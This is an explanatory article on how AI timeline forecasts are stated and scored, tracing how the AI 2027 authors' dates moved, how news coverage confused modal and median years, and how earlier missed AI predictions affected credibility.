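# Communicating AI timelines and the credibility risk of passing dates

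## What does an AI timeline forecast say, and when has it failed?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters publish them, and people who think advanced AI could be dangerous use them to argue that governments and companies should prepare now. Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and they differ by decades. If someone warns that a dangerous technology may arrive in 2027 and it doesn't, the audience may decide that the warning was wrong and ignore even the parts that didn't depend on the date.

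Whether that would be fair depends on what the forecaster claimed, which is often unclear. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects some well-known examples. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance in 2011 of AGI by 2028. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, spoke in September 2024 of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". Of these, only Legg's statement has both a probability and a deadline. Altman's phrase could mean anything from early 2030, if "a few" is two, to 2038, if it is five. Amodei set no latest date, so a late arrival can't prove him wrong. Hassabis said when AGI would begin to happen, but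 not when it would be complete.

### Which milestone?

"AGI" has no agreed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes eight definitions in use. One is met when AI can do most economically valuable work. Another scores an AI against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on that test. A third requires social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

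The RAND paper also distinguishes between when an ability first exists, probably inside one company, when businesses use it widely, and when its effects appear in jobs and productivity. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right. Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

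So a year means little until the forecaster names the milestone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses several:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** At this point, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
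- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and the project treats it as its measure of AGI.

Even when a forecast names a milestone, the forecast year can end with the audience split over whether it was reached. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *broad timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from below, but once they are in the mist they cannot agree on when they entered it. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that existing systems already count as AGI. Ord sets a higher bar for AGI but thinks the question is debatable.

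When a commenter pressed Ord for something measurable, he replied that crisp tests have their own problems. He said a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs depends on the last 1%, some of which people may keep for legal or personal reasons, and that those jobs have little bearing on when AI becomes dangerous. That is a fair point about planning, but a crisp test is still better for credibility because both sides can agree on whether it failed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply its own definition of Anthropic's "powerful AI" before anyone could score the company's prediction.

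### Point predictions, distributions and scenarios

A point prediction gives only a date. One of the nine forecasts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual *State of AI Report*, reads in full, "AGI 2027." The report's own grading rules call for a named event, a threshold and a deadline (State of AI Report, 2026). This forecast has a deadline, but readers must guess the threshold.

An arrival distribution gives a forecaster's probability for each possible year of arrival, and for "later" and "never". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes close to giving a full one. The institute asked panel members for the chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical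 occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. If the panel does come to agree, the experts put a 25% chance on it happening in 2039 or earlier, 50% in 2050 or earlier and 75% in 2065 or earlier.

A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would omit the forecast's condition. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% some years after 2050.

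A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and its author need not think it likely. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call theirs "one of many possible futures". Each added detail makes a story less likely to be entirely right. One with ten independent turns, each 90% likely, has only about a one-in-three chance of being right throughout. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, that vague statements are likelier to be true, but that working through a specific case is valuable even when that case is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues similarly compare preparing for AGI to the work of military planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

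Scenarios also tend to predict dates that are too early. One commenter on Ord's essay compared them to project plans. The commenter might estimate six months for a whole project, but a step-by-step plan would add up to only four because it leaves out unexpected delays.

### The likeliest year and the middle year

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives the following chances for some well-defined AGI milestone. The numbers are invented.

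| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | |

The modal year is the single year with the highest probability. Here it is 2027, assuming that no one year inside "later or never" reaches 20%. The median year is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, which here is 2030. The same forecast therefore yields two summary dates three years apart. They differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could take many decades, and that long tail makes the median later than the mode.

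Suppose the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that things given a 20% chance happen one time in five. The headline "AGI in 2027" will still be wrong four times in five, and each time the forecast will look too early, because 2027 is the earliest year in the table. Using the median year doesn't fix this, since "AGI in 2030" has only a 10% chance of being right. The median works better as a cutoff, because "AGI by the end of 2030" has a 57% chance of being right.

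Real distributions have this shape too. Ord describes the one Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 but has since revised. It peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

News coverage easily mixes the two numbers up. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that articles in the *Guardian* and elsewhere had compared the group's old modal year with a newer median-based date, and had implied that the authors were once confident in 2027. The authors had also moved their medians later, but the comparison mixed that real change with the difference between two statistics. A journalist who quoted the invented forecaster as saying "2027" one month and "2030" the next could report a three-year delay even though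 neither number had changed.

The median also moves later as years pass without AGI. If 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, they remove the 20% for that year and divide each remaining probability by 0.8. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 becomes about 46%, and by the end of 2031 about 56%, so the median moves from 2030 to 2031. To an audience, this recalculation may look like a date that always recedes.

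### What has failed when a date passes

A passing date is any date that was publicly tied to a forecast and went by without the predicted event. How much it counts against the forecast depends on which date it was.

If the modal year, 2027, passes without the predicted event, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the invented forecaster gave that outcome an 80% chance. Rivals who thought the event almost impossible in 2027 did slightly better, and the forecaster should lose a little credibility relative to them. People often judge probabilities more crudely, by which side of 50% they fall on. *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More* (Brogan, 2022) describes this habit, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified. For example, people call a forecast of a 70% chance of rain "wrong" if the day stays dry. Even by that rule, a forecaster who gave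 2027 a 20% chance was on the right side, so calling the uneventful year a refutation mistakes a 20% chance for a prediction that the event would happen.

If the median year ends without the predicted event, that counts moderately against the forecaster, since the forecast gave this outcome about a 50% chance. One such miss reveals little about skill, but a run of them on unrelated questions would suggest that the forecaster habitually expects things too soon.

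A missed date is serious when the forecaster was 90% sure that the AI would arrive by then. Either something improbable has happened or the forecaster was overconfident, and overconfidence is usually the better guess. The invented forecaster has named no such year, since 35% of the probability lies beyond 2031. Amodei has come close to naming one. In January 2025, as Ord quotes him, he said that AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he wrote that a similar level of ability would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". The absence of such AI would be weak evidence against his judgement at the end of 2027 and strong evidence at the end of 2030.

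A forecast can also be right about the event but wrong about the date. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, 23 of them as misses, and finds that the misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It marked that a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report defends the harsh grade on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That seems right as a rule for scoring forecasters, but a government that ignored chips because of the miss would still have made a mistake. Even so, the excuse that a forecast was right but early becomes a little less believable with each year that the event doesn't happen.

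Forecasts have also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Sceptics make dated predictions too. Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. As of December 2026, 2027 is still to come, and the *AI 2027* forecasters again expect a decisive milestone, SAR, that year.

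### What a forecaster stands to lose

Credibility is the extent to which an audience believes a source is competent and honest. When a forecast date passes without the predicted event, listeners may doubt the forecaster's competence or suspect that the forecaster picked an early year for attention. One commenter on Ord's essay found it slightly disingenuous to build a public scenario around the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. One of the scenario's authors replied that the choice was fine as long as the year was reasonably plausible and the authors were open about it.

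A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event, and the cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's trust in warnings, or in their response to them, after earlier false alarms. The term "false alarm" does not fit AI dates well. A tornado warning covers a short period, after which everyone knows whether the tornado came. When a predicted year passes without AGI, the date was wrong, but the warning may still prove right, because AGI could come the year after. Audiences may not make this distinction. Ord writes that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

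Anyone who wants to warn the public can give a near date, which may win attention but discredit the warning when it passes, or a vague one, which may be ignored from the start. Commenters on Ord's essay debated this problem. One had been telling friends that transformative AI "could well be between 2030 and 2040", an answer most of them found uselessly vague. Another predicted that if 2027 passed uneventfully, many people would dismiss the whole group as always wrong, and favoured a later, more conservative date. Someone replied that prudence could equally mean warning people about a grave risk that might come much sooner than they expect, even at odds below 50%.

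## How have the AI 2027 forecasts changed since publication?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose a near date for the AI 2027 forecast. They have since moved it later and then earlier again, and have publicly recorded nearly every change.

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain goes from automating all of its coding to building superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone by mid-2030. The scenario draws on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The authors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and that concrete claims would let people check years later who had been right.

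### Why the authors chose 2027

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. One of his co-authors later explained in an online discussion that the draft was nearly final by then and that shifting it to 2028 would have been a lot of work. The story followed Kokotajlo's view because the group thought one person with the final say would do better than a committee.

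When AI 2027 was published, co-author Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2031, four years after the date in the title. Lifland considered a year plausible enough for a scenario if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecaster's distribution, but conceded that a year between the authors' views would also have been reasonable. The wish to warn people that things could change very soon also had some influence on the choice of year. Lifland denied that anyone had explicitly picked it to help the story spread.

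So the choice of year was partly an accident of drafting, which counts against the suspicion that the group picked an early year to get attention. Still, the scenario's lead author thought AGI probably would not arrive by the year in the title.

### The record since 2018

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of both men's median AGI forecasts. Some of the older entries are based on milestones other than TED-AI, as noted in the table.

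| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 (for a "point of no return") | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (for "transformative AI") |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| November 2023 | 2027 (for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs) | |
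| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The first two entries for Kokotajlo are rough. In 2018, on the forecasting site Metaculus, he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The project guesses that this "maybe" implies a median near 2070.

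The largest changes in the forecasts were towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median moved about four decades earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022, and Lifland's moved almost three decades earlier between 2021 and April 2025. Lifland moved his ten years earlier in July 2022 alone, after AI did far better than he had expected on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

Both men then reversed direction, and in the nine months after publication Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Passing time alone would not move a median that far in nine months, so they had changed their minds. Someone who started following them in April 2025 would have seen their forecasts only move later.

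### The criticism of the first model

One of the research papers published with the scenario used a model to try to justify the early date. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a very long critique of the model.

The model forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder (SC), not of AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* describes an SC as an AI that does a company's coding work at 30 times the speed of its best engineer. One of the model's two methods used time horizon estimates from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate in 2025 and extended the trend to estimate when it would reach the level they thought an SC needed.

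Titotal's main objection concerned the shape of that trend. The forecasters put about 40% of their probability on ordinary exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at fixed intervals. They put about another 40% on a curve in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. On that second curve, the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

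The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point. Titotal pointed out that an AI with a one-nanosecond horizon would reach it on the same schedule. A Reddit user ran a similar test in the project's own code, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder (SC), though the median shifted later, to 2035.

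The 10% figure mattered a great deal, but the forecasters had treated it as certain and offered little evidence for it. Some of their supporting arguments were also weak. They had argued that faster-than-exponential growth was more plausible because companies now release models sooner after training. Titotal showed that this change makes such growth less plausible. If companies held older models longer before release, the real gaps between models were wider than the release dates suggest, and growth was slower. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

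Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors and promised several changes, but disagreed with titotal about method. The project had already posted a revised model in early June without announcing it, and apologised for that. In its reply, it reported new median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, but still a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027. It maintained that its forecast was, "unfortunately", the best in the world, and invited critics to build a better one.

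Even if the model was the best available, it could still be too weak to support a date. Titotal's criticism seriously weakens the claim that the modelling had established 2027 as likely. It weakens the forecasters' personal estimates less, because they had not simply accepted the model's output. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028. He had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify, and he wrote in August 2026 that the later date now looked more accurate. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

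### The January 2026 headlines

The AI Futures Project replaced its model at the end of 2025. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. The forecasters' own estimates changed less than the model's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from the end of 2029 in August 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

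News outlets treated the new model as a retreat. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror*, *Inc.* and the *Washington Post* published similar stories. The project replied with a list of errors in the coverage.

The *Guardian* story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, compared two different statistics when it said that AI would probably be able to code autonomously "in the early 2030s, as opposed to 2027". The 2027 figure was the most likely year. The newer figure came from the project's website, which had run the model once with every input set to its middle value. That can give quite a different date from a true median, which the project normally finds by running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs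 and taking the middle result. For AGI, the fair comparison was Kokotajlo's April 2025 median of 2028 against December 2030.

The website's default display used Lifland's inputs and was labeled as such in the corner, but four of the papers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) was late 2029, more than two years before Lifland's median of early 2032.

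The AI 2027 project complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had turned a possibility into a confident prediction. *Inc.* ran a headline that Kokotajlo had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, AI kills no one until 2030, and then only in one of the two endings.

The coverage did include caveats. The Irish Examiner said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030" and said he was still very uncertain. But both articles compared the wrong numbers. TechCentral.ie then repeated the comparison between 2027 and the early 2030s, and introduced a new error by moving the scenario's extinction date from mid-2030 to "the mid-2030s".

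The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, admitting that it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs and published a table with separate columns for the modal year, the median and the single run with middle inputs. On 22 November 2025, the project had added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* distinguishing the modal year from the medians, but this did not prevent the headlines that appeared weeks later. Before that addition, readers had seen the year in the title for seven months without this explanation, though the text stressed uncertainty elsewhere.

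### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gives each of the scenario's numerical predictions a pace score. A score of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the scores by category and got between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the method, which they summarised as roughly 65%.

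The individual results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The real score reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue hit about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had companies reaching that value in June.
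- METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published. That curve contained an error.

Weighting every prediction equally, rather than averaging by category, would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters chose the lower figure, from the category averages, because they thought it was a better guide. One outside reader still found it generous because it relied on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. One reply was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projection.

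The scenario reaches full coding automation about 21 months after publication and superintelligence after about 33. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would come after about 32 and 51 months, in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved their estimates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By July, new data had led the AI Futures Project to raise its estimate from 65% to about 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70–90%. Part of that rise may reflect a change in what the project counted. For the August grading, it dropped some predictions whose dates were long past, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the poor SWE-bench result. It still acknowledged other failures, calling the scenario's mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss" because there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the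 story described. The scenario's largest numerical error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI.

### Earlier again

The first revision towards earlier dates came on 2 April 2026, less than three months after the headlines. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's AC median earlier by more than a year and Lifland's by about a year and a half. Their TED-AI medians also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

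| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the reasons for the change came from new measurements. Recent models had stayed on a fast trend, and METR had updated its method. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5. Both had previously assumed 5.5 months.

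One reason the date moved earlier is that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by roughly six months. His judgement may well have been correct, but nobody can check it against data the way they can check a doubling time.

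In August Lifland and colleagues reported that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier and that they were more confident in the method. They had stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an AC. They preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 and thought that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. He thought an AC would require an uplift of 20, so uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date because it also includes the effect of automation on the speed of further progress.

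A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledged that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

The medians also don't show how unsure both forecasters still were. The middle 80% of Kokotajlo's forecast for the AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

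The August post also clarified whether the group was predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, which had been unclear until then. From August on, every date assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is a sensible scenario to forecast for anyone arguing for a slowdown, but it makes it harder to judge whether a forecast was wrong. If a government or a company holds AI back, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met, and critics will have to argue about how much the slowdown mattered.

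### November 2026

The group made its largest change since publication on 10 November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, provided there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November the group also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

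The main cause was a report published five days earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying performance data for released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That implies a speed-up from AI of 1.8 times if the contributions are added, or about 1.7 times if they are multiplied. The forecasters used 1.7, and estimated that this put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

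*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates that the labour speed-up needed by now is around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

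Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help rival developers. The evidence that remained public was mainly a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lorica notes that the speed-up estimated from this evidence ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The case for a figure near 2 therefore rests partly on METR's judgement of material that readers cannot see.

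If METR is right, the group's model badly underestimated the speed-up, although critics had complained that it predicted progress that was too fast. Even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The model was probably too confident that progress would stay slow. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

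Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the failure but reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime, they kept the model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The median date for SAR in the remaining futures was February 2027. But they were now relying on a small share of the model's simulations, because the present had been very unlikely under the model, and the median moved later when they also required a modest speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. They therefore added simpler extrapolations, most of which put SAR between July and December 2027. One, based on how much faster Anthropic's staff said they were working, gave mid-2028. They published the post quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

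Mowshowitz (2026) also takes short timelines seriously but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thought the change was in the right direction but put the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility, and he warned against any plan that would fail if superintelligence took longer.

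The new forecast also puts the group's credibility at greater risk than the old one did. In April 2025, even Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without AGI. SAR is a less demanding milestone than AGI, but all the forecasters now say SAR will probably arrive in 2027. If companies develop AI at full speed and the year ends without SAR, that will be stronger evidence against the forecasters' judgement than a 2027 without AGI would have been against the original scenario.

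## How have critics and allies argued over dated AI warnings?

The AI 2027 forecasters work in a field with a long record of missed dates, which their critics often bring up. Some of their allies worry that another miss could make later warnings harder to believe.

### Older missed dates

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many old AI predictions to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy and concluded that early hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science around 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, but none had appeared by the end of 2004.

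Some of the best-known misses look less bad in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was carelessly written, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly expected them to take more than 50 years.

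The missed dates did do damage. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier over-optimism. Governments also cut funding, but at least some of those cuts followed poor results in particular projects such as machine translation, so the missed dates were not the only cause.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known recent AI prediction to miss its date. At a Toronto conference in 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he added "or 10 at most", but retellings often leave that out, so the public remembers only the five-year figure. By 2026 the ten years had also passed, and radiologists were still in high demand.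 Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, found that the Mayo Clinic, an early user of AI in radiology, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since the prediction.

The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on regulation, insurance and the rest of the job, since diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. If hospitals had followed the advice, they would have made a staff shortage worse.

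In 2025 Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That may be true, but it would not have helped a student who had given up radiology because of him. Hinton nonetheless became one of the most prominent people to warn about AI in 2023, though critics still cite the missed prediction.

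### Worries from allies

In 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction, and politicians began to respond. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risks, was glad of the attention but feared it had come too soon. He thought AI that dangerous was probably more than ten years away. If he was right, he expected that by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some everyday harms, but nothing close to extinction. The alarm of 2023 would seem silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. Leaders would then be harder to persuade, even though the most dangerous period might only be starting.

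Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted campaigners to say openly that they didn't know when the AI they were warning about would arrive, that it could well take more than a decade, and that some decisions still couldn't wait. One reader objected that by 2033 AI would be doing such impressive things that few people would feel misled, which Ó hÉigeartaigh called a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought people would enjoy the benefits, see little harm and decide that the "doomers" had cried wolf. Which reader is right depends on whether people compare the AI of the day with the AI of 2023 or with the catastrophe they had heard about. The speed of progress in 2026 supports the first reader's prediction that AI would be impressive, but it doesn't show what the public would conclude.

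*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI write, proposed that the community pause and reconsider its focus on doom if the world still felt "basically like it does today" in January 2028. The writer compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls too far. Without a date set in advance, the writer expected people to say in 2028 that timelines had turned out a little longer but AGI was just around the corner, and to keep saying so.

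The writer also suspected that old emotional pain was affecting how people saw AI, and that two decades of frightening people into action had burnt many of them out. This is speculative, as the writer admitted, but the stop-loss doesn't depend on it. If everyone agrees beforehand what would count as a miss, a miss is harder to explain away. For example, the writer noticed that defenders could claim *AI 2027* had gone viral and so prevented its own prediction from coming true.

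The first person to reply to the post said that 2028 was the wrong test. Most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a quiet 2027 would not contradict them. But another commenter pointed out that outsiders see *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report in which Leopold Aschenbrenner also expected AGI by 2027, rather than a survey of those people's views, because surprising predictions get more attention. The first replier agreed that many people would come away thinking the community had confidently predicted short timelines, and wanted someone to produce similar work about longer ones.

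The post's writer asked whether *AI 2027* used such a short timeline because its authors believed it or because it would scare people. Kokotajlo replied that he had "honestly thought the timeline was that short", and his recorded forecasts from the drafting period support this. He added that he now put the 50% point at the end of 2028.

### Should someone who believes a short date say it?

Kokotajlo's sincerity did not satisfy his ally Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was one of the first people to warn about AI and is among the most pessimistic about it. In the comments on his own post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) said the scenario's title had sacrificed credibility "come 2027" for a short-term gain, and that this hurt people who were more cooperative. He had kept quiet because he didn't expect a complaint to have any effect.

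Kokotajlo was fairly confident that the group would have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained. The team had run a survey to choose the name, and his own first two choices also contained "2027". His third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", is the only one of the three he now thinks would have been better. Another commenter thought the title hardly mattered, because nobody would hold it against the group if AI progress was plainly extraordinary by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it wasn't. The claim about "AI 2029" is doubtful, because a scenario with that title would still have two years left at that point.

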